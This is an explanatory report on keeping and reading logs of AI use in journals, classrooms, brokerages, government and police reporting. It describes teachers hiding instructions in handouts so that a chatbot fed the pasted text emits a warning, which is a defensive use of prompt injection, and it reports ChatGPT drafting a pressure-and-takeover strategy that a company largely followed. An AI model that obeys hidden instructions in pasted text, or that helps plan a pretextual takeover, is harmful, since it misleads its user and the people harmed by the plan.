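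Journals that ask authors directly about AI use have had more disclosures. BMJ Group made disclosure mandatory in April 2024, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the answers over the following months in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues did the same for the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. Other studies have looked for disclosure statements in published articles. They include *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, *Lexical Diffusion* (which covers the journal *Ophthalmology Science*), and *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* by Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026).

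| Source | What it covers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | 633 articles in *Ophthalmology Science*, January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | 2,046 empirical articles in medical education | 2.5% |
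| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers in many fields, 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |

He and Bu's disclosure figure is probably too low. They counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they may have missed separate declarations such as those Elsevier recommends. Their estimate of AI writing covers groups of papers rather than individual ones, and it can't distinguish drafting from light editing, which some journals exempt from disclosure.

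Even the highest rate in the table is still far below the rates researchers report in surveys. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), the published version of the BMJ study, gives a range of 28 to 76 percent for those surveys. Some of the gap must come from the difference in questions, because a researcher who uses AI for some tasks may not have used it on a particular manuscript.

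Wolfrath and colleagues compared disclosure with use in the same articles by running a commercial AI detector on them. It flagged 195 articles as probably containing more than 10 percent AI-generated text, and only six of these included a disclosure of AI use. But the detector also flagged up to 2.2 percent of each month's articles from before generative AI became popular, and most of those flags were probably mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of articles, about 70 of the 195 had nothing to disclose. Six disclosures among the remaining 125 would still be less than 5 percent.

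Journal policies on AI don't seem to have made much difference so far. He and Bu found that AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly the share of journals that have one. Some policies may have been too new to affect papers already on their way to publication.

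Authors have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals don't explain how they weigh a disclosure, so authors may fear that a well-written paper will score lower if they admit AI helped. Many journals also require disclosure when AI revises or edits a text but not when it checks the grammar, and authors may struggle to say which of these a chatbot did. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* reports that the editors interviewed mostly expected authors to name the tool and the task and accept responsibility for the material, but that disclosures often lacked these basics or put them in the wrong place.

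Journals differ on where authors should disclose AI use. *JAMA* now asks for a specific disclosure in the acknowledgments, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), whereas JMIR tells authors not to put it there.

### Proposals for a fuller record

An international group is trying to write one AI disclosure standard for all journals. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft, open for consultation from July to October 2026. Authors would disclose any AI use that substantively influenced the research or its reporting, including by shaping or replacing human judgment. To decide what to disclose, they would ask whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know. The draft sorts AI uses into 18 research tasks, from generating ideas to editing.

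The group also asks whether authors whose AI use did not exceed the threshold should have to say so. A missing statement may now mean that the authors used no AI, thought their use too minor to mention, hid it, or never considered the question. A compulsory declaration would make all authors consider the question, and anyone hiding substantial use would have to make a false statement, for which a journal could later hold them to account.

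On logs, the consultation asks only whether authors should report that they kept prompts or logs, and on what terms others can see them. With that information, an editor would at least know whether there were records to request.

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'*, proposes a more detailed record called an AI Provenance Passport. It would cover six subjects:

- the AI system and how the researchers accessed it
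- the stage of research, the task and how independently the AI worked
- the material and data the researchers gave it
- what they did with its output
- who checked the output and took responsibility
- the safeguards for integrity, privacy and reproducibility

Each passport would have three layers: a short public summary, machine-readable metadata, and audit evidence with restricted access. Authors would report in more detail when the AI's contribution was more important, autonomous or risky. Reviewers, editors and publishers would also file passports when they used AI in ways that mattered.

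For the paper with the altered claim about deaths, the public layer might record that a chatbot edited the discussion section and a named author checked it, while the restricted layer would hold the exchange itself. Restricting access would avoid a drawback of JMIR's appendix, since a conversation about an unpublished study may contain patient details or data that the authors can't release. Nobody has yet shown that the passport works. Mohiyeddini presents it as a framework to test and calls for pilots that measure how long it takes to fill in, how accurate the entries are and whether reviewers understand them. The passport also could not prevent deliberate misconduct.

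Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that better disclosure forms won't be enough, because disclosing AI help hurts authors' reputations, especially when the help was substantial. Loi proposes a new publication outside the usual competition for prestige. Disclosure would be mandatory, and reviewers would try to reproduce the work from its documentation. Loi wrote the article with AI and included prompt logs and records of the changes made. The logs are "representative", so readers see only the exchanges Loi chose.

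### The case against asking for prompts

Some critics doubt that information about AI use is worth collecting. A strong version of this view, from an opinion piece, holds that asking whether and how much someone used AI produces little of value and encourages a culture of confession. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, tested this claim against 41 research and sector sources and 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, and found the evidence mixed. Most institutions that allow AI require disclosure, which shows they value it, but they have no common form for it and many students don't comply.

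The equivalent argument for journals is that a paper depends on its data and methods, and its authors are responsible for both however they wrote the text. An editor can catch the false claim about deaths by comparing it with the results, and the correction is the same whether the chatbot or the author introduced the error. On this view, a journal that wants better papers should ask for the data before the prompts.

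This argument is persuasive for wording, but less so when AI made choices that don't appear in the finished paper. If an assistant suggested dropping 40 patients from the analysis, and the paper reports only the patients who remained, a reviewer could check every number without learning about the other 40. A good methods section would mention them, but the log is useful when the methods section leaves them out or when the author never noticed what the assistant had done.

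Some participants in the consultation that Weaver and colleagues are running raise a more practical objection, that detailed records of how authors checked AI output are an excessive burden. The first round also produced a warning against turning disclosure into a box-ticking exercise or a means of punishment.

### First Proof and the problem of who did the work

Sometimes a reviewer needs to know who solved a problem as well as whether the solution is right. First Proof, a series of tests that a group of mathematicians began in February 2026, depended on knowing both. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. They wanted to find out whether AI systems could solve such questions without an expert's help. They let anyone take part and said that participants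 should "ideally" share a complete transcript of their interaction with the AI.

OpenAI said that an unreleased model might have solved five of the ten problems. But The Stack reported that the company's researchers had prompted the model as it worked and had not kept clear records of the transcripts. The Harvard Department of Mathematics said that for some entries, it was hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself and how much mathematicians had guided it.

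For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each entrant had to supply a system that used only publicly available models and could attempt all ten problems within 24 hours without further human input. The system had to log its inputs, outputs and reasoning, and the organisers had to be free to publish those logs. They started each system on a fresh cloud computer under their own account, and collected the solutions and logs when it finished. They describe the autonomy of these entries as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" for the first batch.

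These logs are better evidence than a participant's transcript because the organisers controlled both the machine and the record, which left entrants little opportunity to coach a model during the test or edit its log afterwards. The logs did not establish whether the proofs were correct, so the organisers recruited 30 expert referees, who read the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that passed.

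The method was practical because only four systems needed testing. A journal couldn't do the same for a paper that took two years to write. The organisers went back to requesting a complete transcript, along with a record of the tokens used or their cost, for an informal public round that began on 17 June. They said they would not verify autonomy in that round.

### Three ways to collect a student's log

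Teachers can question the student who did the work, and they often care more about what the student learned than about the finished product. Rules vary widely across Ansari's 55 policy documents, and only four prohibit AI by default. Hong Kong Metropolitan University and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences want students to list each tool and its purpose, while the University of Toronto asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs. The sample over-represents Britain and counts documents rather than universities, so it can't be used to estimate how common each rule is.

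A software engineering course in New Jersey has one of the more demanding rules, requiring students to submit logs of all their interactions with AI assistants for every project assignment. The logs must include every team member's prompts, the model's output, and the results of any tools the model ran. If the assistant ran the project's tests, for example, the log must show the terminal output, so a grader can check any claim by the assistant that the tests passed.

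Students have to work out how to get these logs from the software they use. Google's command-line assistant saves them in a folder on the student's computer. ChatGPT users have to export their chat history and pick out the conversations that belong to the project. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, exports only its chat sessions, so even a conscientious student may submit a log that omits code Copilot suggested outside a chat.

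The University of Glasgow's *Student logbook / GenAI statement* (2024) describes a gentler approach. First-year students append a detailed, structured log to their assignment. In later years, students write a reflective paragraph guided by questions they choose from a list, such as what they asked the AI, how they used the output, and which sections contain AI-generated text or ideas. The New Jersey logs record the conversation much more completely. Glasgow asks what the student did afterwards, which a chat log leaves out, but the teacher has to take the student's word for it.

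In the conference abstract *LLM conversation transcripts* (2026), Bhandari proposes that students work through a problem with a chatbot and submit a link to the session as homework, with two short reflections. In one they explain why they worded a key question as they did, and in the other they describe a moment when the model surprised, confused or misled them. The teacher could open the link to confirm that the conversation took place and that no other team had submitted the same one. Bhandari concedes that no such check is foolproof, but argues that a convincing fake with a working link is much harder to produce than made-up handwritten answers.

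*LLM Conversation Transcripts in Software Engineering* (Gehringer and Bhandari, 2026) describes a master's-level course at North Carolina State University where students had to use AI on two team projects and submit links to their sessions. The teachers did not grade the transcripts, to give students less reason to polish them.

The researchers sorted 70 prompts by whether the student wanted a solution ("Fix this Ruby method so that it passes the failing test cases") or an explanation. Most prompts in both projects asked for solutions, including 13 of the 16 from the first. Sixteen prompts is very few for nine team projects. The researchers excluded some conversations, such as those with a single prompt, but students may also have prompted the AI in sessions they never linked.

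### Policing students and grading the process

A teacher can read the same log to enforce a rule or to assess how a student worked. If a course lets students ask a chatbot to explain code but not to write it, a teacher enforcing that rule looks for prompts like "write this function for me" and penalises students for them. Students then have a reason to leave such prompts out, and they are least likely to be penalised if they submit an empty log.

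A teacher who grades the process might allow that prompt and look at what came next. A student who tested the function, found a bug and asked about it would score higher than one who moved on without testing it. Students would not need to hide the request, but they would have a reason to add thoughtful questions to impress the teacher. Gehringer and Bhandari avoided much of this problem by giving no marks for transcripts. Their students had less to gain from editing them, but the teachers could not use the logs to decide grades.

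*Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (Xu, Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a course at the University of Maryland that kept the two purposes largely separate. In most of the weekly labs, the 87 students could ask AI to explain or debug code but not to complete the lab. The teachers enforced this without logs, by questioning students face to face about their code and by hiding instructions in each handout that would make a chatbot produce a warning or a visible marker if a student pasted the text in. The hidden instructions caught two or three students.

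In two later labs, students learned to program with AI, and the teachers collected their prompt histories. Students who used Cursor, an AI code editor, exported theirs with a built-in button. Xu and colleagues sorted the prompts by purpose and found that about half were requests to refine something the AI had already made. Requests for an explanation made up only 3 percent of the prompts in the first lab, and there were none in the second. The students hadn't broken any rule, but a teacher could use this finding to change the next year's course.

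Reading logs takes time. The first of those two labs was small, but it produced 744 prompts, about nine for each submission. At one minute for each prompt and its answer, a teacher would need more than 12 hours to read them all. *Dangerous Questions in Astronomy Education* (2025) offers a cover sheet on which students transcribe all their AI interactions in red, and acknowledges that instructors need significant extra time to read and respond to it.

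That cover sheet also requires students to check at least one of the AI's answers against outside sources and document what they found. Those who didn't use AI on the assignment must have a relevant conversation with it afterwards, so nobody can hand in a blank log. These requirements partly answer a complaint in Times Higher Education that a long appendix of transcripts does little to demonstrate judgment. Checking whether the chatbot was right takes some judgment, and the teacher can see the result.

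Ansari would add a conversation with the student. Ansari thinks a rule that limits AI on unsupervised work only makes misuse less convenient unless the teacher can also confirm what the student can do, such as through an oral defence. Of the 55 policy documents, 21 mention checks on the process or oral questioning. The Maryland teachers thought their students understood their code better than the previous year's class, which had not faced oral questions. They could not tell whether the students had learned more or whether the questions had only revealed what they knew.

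### Whether students comply

The best-known figure on compliance comes from Chahna Gonsalves's study of a mandatory AI declaration at King's College London's business school. QS Insights Magazine reports that 74 percent of students who used AI tools did not declare it, while Ansari reports that 74 percent of all students did not complete the declaration. In Ansari's version, some of those students may have skipped the form because they had nothing to declare. Gonsalves described the form as an exploratory step towards a culture of transparency.

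Ansari also cites a survey of 94 law students in Brazil, in which 71 percent said they don't disclose AI use in their work. By contrast, every student in a University of Cape Town course completed the declaration, and staff who read the forms had the impression that only a handful were dishonest. Garcia Ramos's *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use* describes a more detailed, mandatory form at Louisiana State University, on which chemistry students had to record every instance of AI use, with the tool, purpose and outcome. Like the Cape Town declaration, it can show only what students were willing to report.

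The Maryland course comes closest to comparing logs with statements. In the first lab that required AI, 82 of the 87 students submitted prompt histories, and the other five did not submit the lab. For two larger team assignments, the teachers invited students to disclose AI use but did not require it, and offered a little extra credit for innovative uses. Teams reported some AI use in 66 percent of submissions for the first assignment and 44 percent for the second. The teachers collected no prompts for these assignments, so they could not tell whether the other teams had avoided AI or failed to mention it. They thought they saw signs of AI coding tools in every final project.

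These numbers don't show that requiring logs makes students more honest. The lab required everyone to use AI, so nobody had a reason to hide it, and the log was part of the required submission. On the assignments, both AI use and disclosure were optional.

No controlled study appears to have compared submitted logs with plain statements, either for coursework or for journal papers. An experiment has tested whether logs help reviewers find flaws in AI-written research, but not whether people report their own AI use honestly. To test honesty, a university could randomly assign students on the same assignment to submit either a log or a statement. It would need an independent record to check them against, such as the provider-side log for university-managed accounts, though this would miss any student who used a personal account.

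## AI records in workplaces and public bodies

In workplaces and public bodies, an AI chat often becomes a record without anyone planning it, whereas journals and teachers who want a log tell people in advance. Record-keeping laws in finance and government depend mainly on what a document is about, whatever software holds it, so a chat's subject can be enough to make it a record. A user may also paste part of a chat into an e-mail or workplace message, which the employer then stores like any other.

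The setting determines who can ask to see the record. The housing analyst in the earlier example worked for a city, so a resident might obtain the chat about the vacancy rate through a public records request, without a lawsuit. At a brokerage, a regulator's examiners could ask for a similar chat, but the public could not. When a police officer drafts a report with AI, the defendant usually has the most at stake.

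### A takeover plan preserved in workplace messages

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Will (2026) ruled for the former owners of Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater video game *Subnautica*. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio in 2021 for $500 million. It also promised a further payment, known as an earnout, of $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a total of $250 million. The contract gave operational control to the two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and to Ted Gill, who ran the business, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for cause.

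In spring 2025, Krafton's finance team projected that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June, Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned him in a Slack message that firing the three men for cause probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also responded that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He passed this on to Park and complained that under the contract "we can only be dragged around".

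At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked the chatbot what to do if the negotiations failed. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. The judge found that Krafton followed most of the strategy's recommendations over the next month.

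| ChatGPT's advice | What Krafton did, according to the opinion |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, which falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the sequel |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Took control of the studio's publishing account on Steam, an online game store, so the studio could not release the sequel |
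| Prepare legal materials and log all communications | Sent a letter demanding that the founders return to their old roles, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |
| Offer key staff reasons to stay and line up replacements | The opinion describes no retention offers |
| Combine legal and financial pressure with support and incentives | Discussed a buyout with Gill after taking control of Steam |

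When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on 27 June that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton fired the three men on 1 July. The only reason it gave in its letters was that they intended to release the game prematurely.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The opinion identifies only one deleted chat, the early June one about cancelling the earnout, and the court knew ChatGPT's answer because Kim had told Park on Slack. The no-deal strategy survived because he had shared it with Yoon. These copies are much less complete than a log, since the message to Park contains only Kim's one-line account of an answer and the strategy is an output without the conversation that produced it. The opinion quotes none of Kim's prompts, so a reader can't tell how he framed his questions or whether ChatGPT warned him that the plan might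 breach the contract. The judge imposed no penalty for the deletions and drew no adverse inference, meaning she did not assume that the missing chats would have hurt Krafton's case.

The surviving messages were most useful as evidence of motive. During the lawsuit, Krafton stopped relying on the premature release and argued instead that the founders had secretly given up their roles, and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data. The contract required an "intentional act of fraud or dishonesty", and Will found none. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles, and the men had copied the data to protect the studio's work, although the judge thought the downloads were wrong. The court could have reached those conclusions without any evidence from ChatGPT.

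Krafton also had to show that it would have fired the three men over the downloads, which it discovered only after the dismissals. The judge relied on Project X, Park's warning and Kim's complaint about what ChatGPT had told him, which together showed that Krafton's real concern in June was the cost of the earnout. The judge found its executives' testimony on this point not credible and called the new reasons pretextual. In the dismissal letters, Krafton claimed that the game wasn't ready, but the messages show that its chief executive was looking for a way out of the payment a month earlier. Much of that evidence came from ordinary conversation between colleagues, so the chatbot's advice added to a case that was already strong.

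The court reinstated Gill as chief executive, ordered Krafton to give him back control of Steam, and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days to 15 September 2026. It left damages for later, but the parties settled before they were decided, and Gill left the studio again, as Holt reported in July (*Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*, 2026).

### Whether a broker's prompt is a communication

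Krafton's messages came out because of a lawsuit, but broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep many of their messages even if nobody sues. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a broker-dealer to preserve the communications it sends and receives "relating to its business as such", expressly including internal memoranda. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, explains that firms must keep most business records for at least three years, but that no regulator has decided whether these include AI prompts and outputs.

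Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, describe a hypothetical compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to write a procedure for reviewing employees' trades. The firm adopts the procedure, which lacks some key elements. When FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, asks who wrote it, the officer admits using ChatGPT and has kept neither the prompts nor the answers. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and to supervise the officer.

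The firm could reply that a prompt is a command to software, and that a communication ordinarily means an exchange between people. Brokers aren't expected to keep every search query or spreadsheet instruction. The firm could also argue that writing a compliance procedure isn't part of its "business as such", which is trading securities. That argument has looked weaker since February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar one from Arete Wealth Management, which had failed to keep text messages about compliance and outside sales.

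FINRA already treats messages that a firm's chatbot sends to customers as the firm's own communications. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that prompts are indirect messages to the AI company's staff, who may review them. They cite the *Heppner* privilege ruling, reasoning that the chats could have lost protection only if people could view them. They read too much into the ruling, because Judge Rakoff didn't need to find that anyone at Anthropic had read the chats.

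The purpose of the rule provides a better argument for keeping the chats. Brokers must have procedures that are reasonably designed to make staff comply with the law. An examiner can see from the finished procedure that something is missing, but not why. The chat might show that the officer never asked about the missing element, or that ChatGPT suggested including it and the officer took it out. An examiner would probably treat the second case as more serious, even though the finished procedure would be the same.

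### What FINRA suggests keeping

FINRA's advice on AI logs is more specific than the SEC's rule, but it isn't binding. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, says monitoring an AI tool "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". It also mentions recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people check the outputs regularly for errors and bias. An investigator may need to know which version gave a logged answer, because the same prompt may get a different answer after an update.

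The report asks firms to consider how they will monitor an agent's access to systems and track its actions and decisions. It warns that tasks with many steps can be hard to trace or explain. If an agent summarizing one customer's account includes another customer's holdings by mistake, a log of prompts and outputs might show only the error. A log of the agent's actions could also show that it had opened the wrong account and whether the firm's controls should have stopped it.

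*Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert) describes the agents that brokers told FINRA they were exploring, from software development agents to agents that execute trades. Ruppert states that the post creates no new legal requirements, unlike the EU's rules on logging for high-risk AI systems. FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, is more cautious about what agents should be able to do. In it, FINRA suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

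Some firms also try to make an agent's work traceable to a person. Saurack reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login and a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. Because the logins are separate, an investigator can tell which agent opened a file and which manager to question.

Keeping these logs creates costs beyond storage. A prompt about a customer's portfolio creates another copy of confidential information, and a firm that treats it as a record may have to protect that copy for three years. Under the SEC's privacy rule, Regulation S-P, firms must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, even if the breach happened at a supplier. A log held by an AI company could therefore expose a broker to a breach it would otherwise have avoided. Saurack advises firms to make AI suppliers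 accept the same duties to protect data and report breaches, and to check that the suppliers don't train models on client information.

Employees lose some privacy too. Diamond and Sheridan recommend that cautious firms limit business use to approved, supervised platforms that keep prompts and responses. A supervisor could then read questions that an employee might have been embarrassed to ask a colleague. Some employees may respond by using AI less, as workers did in an experiment where an evaluator could see whether they followed the AI's advice. Others may go back to a personal account, which is how the hypothetical compliance officer lost the record.

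The securities industry wants the SEC to narrow its record-keeping rules. Its main trade association, SIFMA, sent the SEC a letter in October 2025 about communications in general, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025). According to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* (2025), the letter complained that the rules are too broad, outdated and burdensome. The SEC had earlier brought a series of cases against firms whose staff did business in text messages that nobody kept, and Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, has since criticised that campaign as overreaching. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Even a clearer test would not settle whether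 a prompt is a communication, unless the SEC also addressed that question.

### Officials' chats and freedom of information

Members of the public can often ask for a government's records, though they can't inspect a broker's. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request information that a public authority holds. In early 2025, the magazine *New Scientist* used it to ask for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. His department refused at first because the history mixed personal and official use. The magazine narrowed its request to the official part, and the department released that part.

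Kyle asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. The department said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials. The chats don't include that advice, so they can't confirm or refute the department's claim. They show that a minister asked a chatbot a policy question and what it answered, which a reader could not have learned from a published policy on AI adoption.

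In Washington State, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX requested city staff's AI chats and received thousands of pages from Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used ChatGPT for work including e-mails to residents and policy documents. The state's Public Records Act covers "any writing containing information relating to the conduct of government" that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, which includes a prompt about city business. A resident who received one of the e-mails could not reliably tell from the wording who or what had drafted it. A reporter with the chat could compare the official's instructions and ChatGPT's draft with the e-mail the city sent, and see whether anyone had edited the draft.

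People who request an official's chat can get it only if the official kept it. The US National Archives has a rule for federal agencies' working files that predates chatbots but can also be applied to them. Agencies must keep drafts and rough notes if staff other than the author received them for official purposes and if they contain unique information that helps explain the agency's decisions. Applied to Krafton, the rule would be more likely to cover the strategy that Kim sent to Yoon than the chat that Kim had alone and deleted. Limiting the rule to shared documents sensibly avoids storing every rough note, but it can miss an official's most important thinking, which may happen in a chatbot conversation that no colleague ever sees.

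British freedom of information law covers information that someone else holds on an authority's behalf, so it still applies when an official uses a private chatbot account for government business. But the authority may have to ask the official to search that account, which means relying on the person whose conduct is in question.

Releasing chats also takes staff time, because someone has to separate official conversations from personal ones, as Kyle's department did, and remove private details about residents or colleagues that staff pasted in. A British government department can refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which the regulations treat as 24 hours of work. A request for every chat in a department would almost certainly exceed that limit, though a request for one minister's prompts on one subject may fit within it.

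### First drafts of police reports

The dispute over AI-drafted police reports began with Draft One, which Axon, a maker of body cameras and Tasers, introduced in 2024. The software turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the software did not save the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

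If a police report drafted by AI and signed by an officer wrongly states that a man reached for his waistband, the software may have misunderstood the audio and the officer may have missed the mistake, or the officer may have added the statement. A defence lawyer would question the officer very differently in each case. Without the AI's original draft, an officer could blame the software for a false statement and nobody could check. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI.

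California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Agencies must also keep an audit trail that identifies, at a minimum, any video or audio footage the software used and who used AI to create or edit the report.

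In the example, the defence could check whether the first draft mentions the waistband. If it doesn't, the phrase was added during editing. If it does, the defence can use the audit trail to identify the recording, then check what was said and whether the video shows the movement. The law doesn't expressly require agencies to keep each later version, so the records may not show when a change was made or whether the officer asked the AI to make it. They also can't show how carefully the officer read the draft before signing.

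Storing the text should cost little, since agencies already store the much larger video files. Confidentiality is a greater concern. A draft may name victims and witnesses or include unrelated remarks the camera picked up, and an officer may have removed these from the final report for good reason. SB 524 restricts what software suppliers can do with the information police give them, but the agency still has to protect the draft.

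Officers also have reason to worry that a lawyer will blame them for the software's mistakes. The law addresses this by not treating an AI draft as an officer's statement. The defence can still use the draft to ask why the officer kept or changed a sentence, but the officer vouches only for the signed report.

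## Measuring reliance on AI from a log

A defence lawyer who has the first AI draft of a police report can check whether the officer left any of the AI's mistakes in. A police chief might want to know how often officers leave such mistakes in across hundreds of reports. Employers and teachers have similar questions about their staff and students. A log seems an obvious place to look, since it records what the AI wrote and at least some of what the person did in response.

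### Two kinds of mistake

A person who accepts an AI output that is wrong is over-relying on the AI. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an output that is right. Each has its own rate:

- over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Someone who accepts every AI suggestion has an over-reliance rate of 100 percent and an under-reliance rate of zero, and these figures are reversed for someone who rejects every suggestion.

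Suppose two officers each receive 100 suggested sentences from drafting software, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and accept or reject them one at a time.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 76 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Acceptances in the log | 90 | 90 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 0% |

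The second officer did better on both measures, but both logs record 90 acceptances. A reviewer who knew that 20 of the suggestions were wrong, but not which 20, still couldn't tell the officers apart. Only 80 suggestions were right, so anyone who accepted 90 must have accepted at least 10 wrong ones and may have accepted all 20. The over-reliance rate could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, and the under-reliance rate anywhere from 0 to 12.5 percent. To narrow these ranges, someone has to check individual sentences against evidence outside the log, such as the camera footage. The share of an agent's proposed actions that a person approves has the same limitation.

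Over-reliance gets harder to measure as AI systems improve, because there are fewer wrong suggestions for users to accept. If one suggestion in 100 is wrong, a reviewer has to examine about 2,000 to find 20 errors. With only 20 errors, one more accepted error raises the measured rate of over-reliance by five percentage points.

### What counts as accepting an answer

The officers in the example had to accept or reject each sentence, but most chatbots don't require this. A reviewer has to infer acceptance from what the user wrote afterwards or from the finished work, and the two can lead to different conclusions.

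In *Give me the code*, Alves and Cipriano (2024) studied mostly first-year computing students at Lusófona University in Portugal during the 2022/23 school year. As part of a larger programming project, the students could ask ChatGPT for help with reading a large data file about musicians. The instructions were to get one solution, ask for an alternative, compare them, and write down which they had chosen and why. Submitting the ChatGPT log was optional and worth half a point out of 20. Of the 65 groups whose projects passed at least half of the course's tests, 37 (69 students) submitted a log. Most of them probably used GPT-3.5, the free model at the time.

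In 47.2 percent of the logs, the students wrote that they had chosen one of ChatGPT's solutions. When Alves and Cipriano read the project code, they found that 72.2 percent had used one fully or partly. The share who had used one fully was 44.4 percent, close to the share who said they had chosen one. Much of the gap may therefore come from students who borrowed part of an answer and didn't think of that as using it, rather than from students hiding what they did. One group wrote in a single sentence that it hadn't used what ChatGPT provided and that it had ended up using the function ChatGPT suggested.

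The logs were more reliable evidence of whether students had followed the instructions. In 38.9 percent of cases, students never asked for an alternative solution, although the exercise required one.

Alves and Cipriano interpret students' choice between two solutions as a sign of critical thinking, which is generous because the exercise required students to give a reason for their choice. The study measures how often students adopted ChatGPT's code but doesn't mark each suggestion right or wrong, so its figures can't be used to calculate over-reliance or under-reliance rates.

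### Who decides that an answer was wrong

In one of the Portuguese logs, a group of students asked ChatGPT how to improve a function that probably wasn't working. ChatGPT answered that the function contained duplicated code. The students couldn't find any duplication and objected over several prompts, but ChatGPT kept giving the same answer. Alves and Cipriano read the function themselves and found that ChatGPT was wrong. Someone who had only the conversation might have concluded that the students were struggling to understand good advice.

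School mathematics is easier to judge because the teacher has an answer key. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025). Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI.

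PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time, and students copied its wrong answers onto their worksheets. A student who copied everything would have an over-reliance rate of 100 percent, and a teacher could calculate that rate from the log, the worksheet and the answer key. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had the AI, a harm that students with GPT Tutor largely avoided.

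The 51 percent figure is out of date because newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. A student who copies from one today will hand in fewer wrong answers but still miss the practice, and an over-reliance rate doesn't measure that missed practice.

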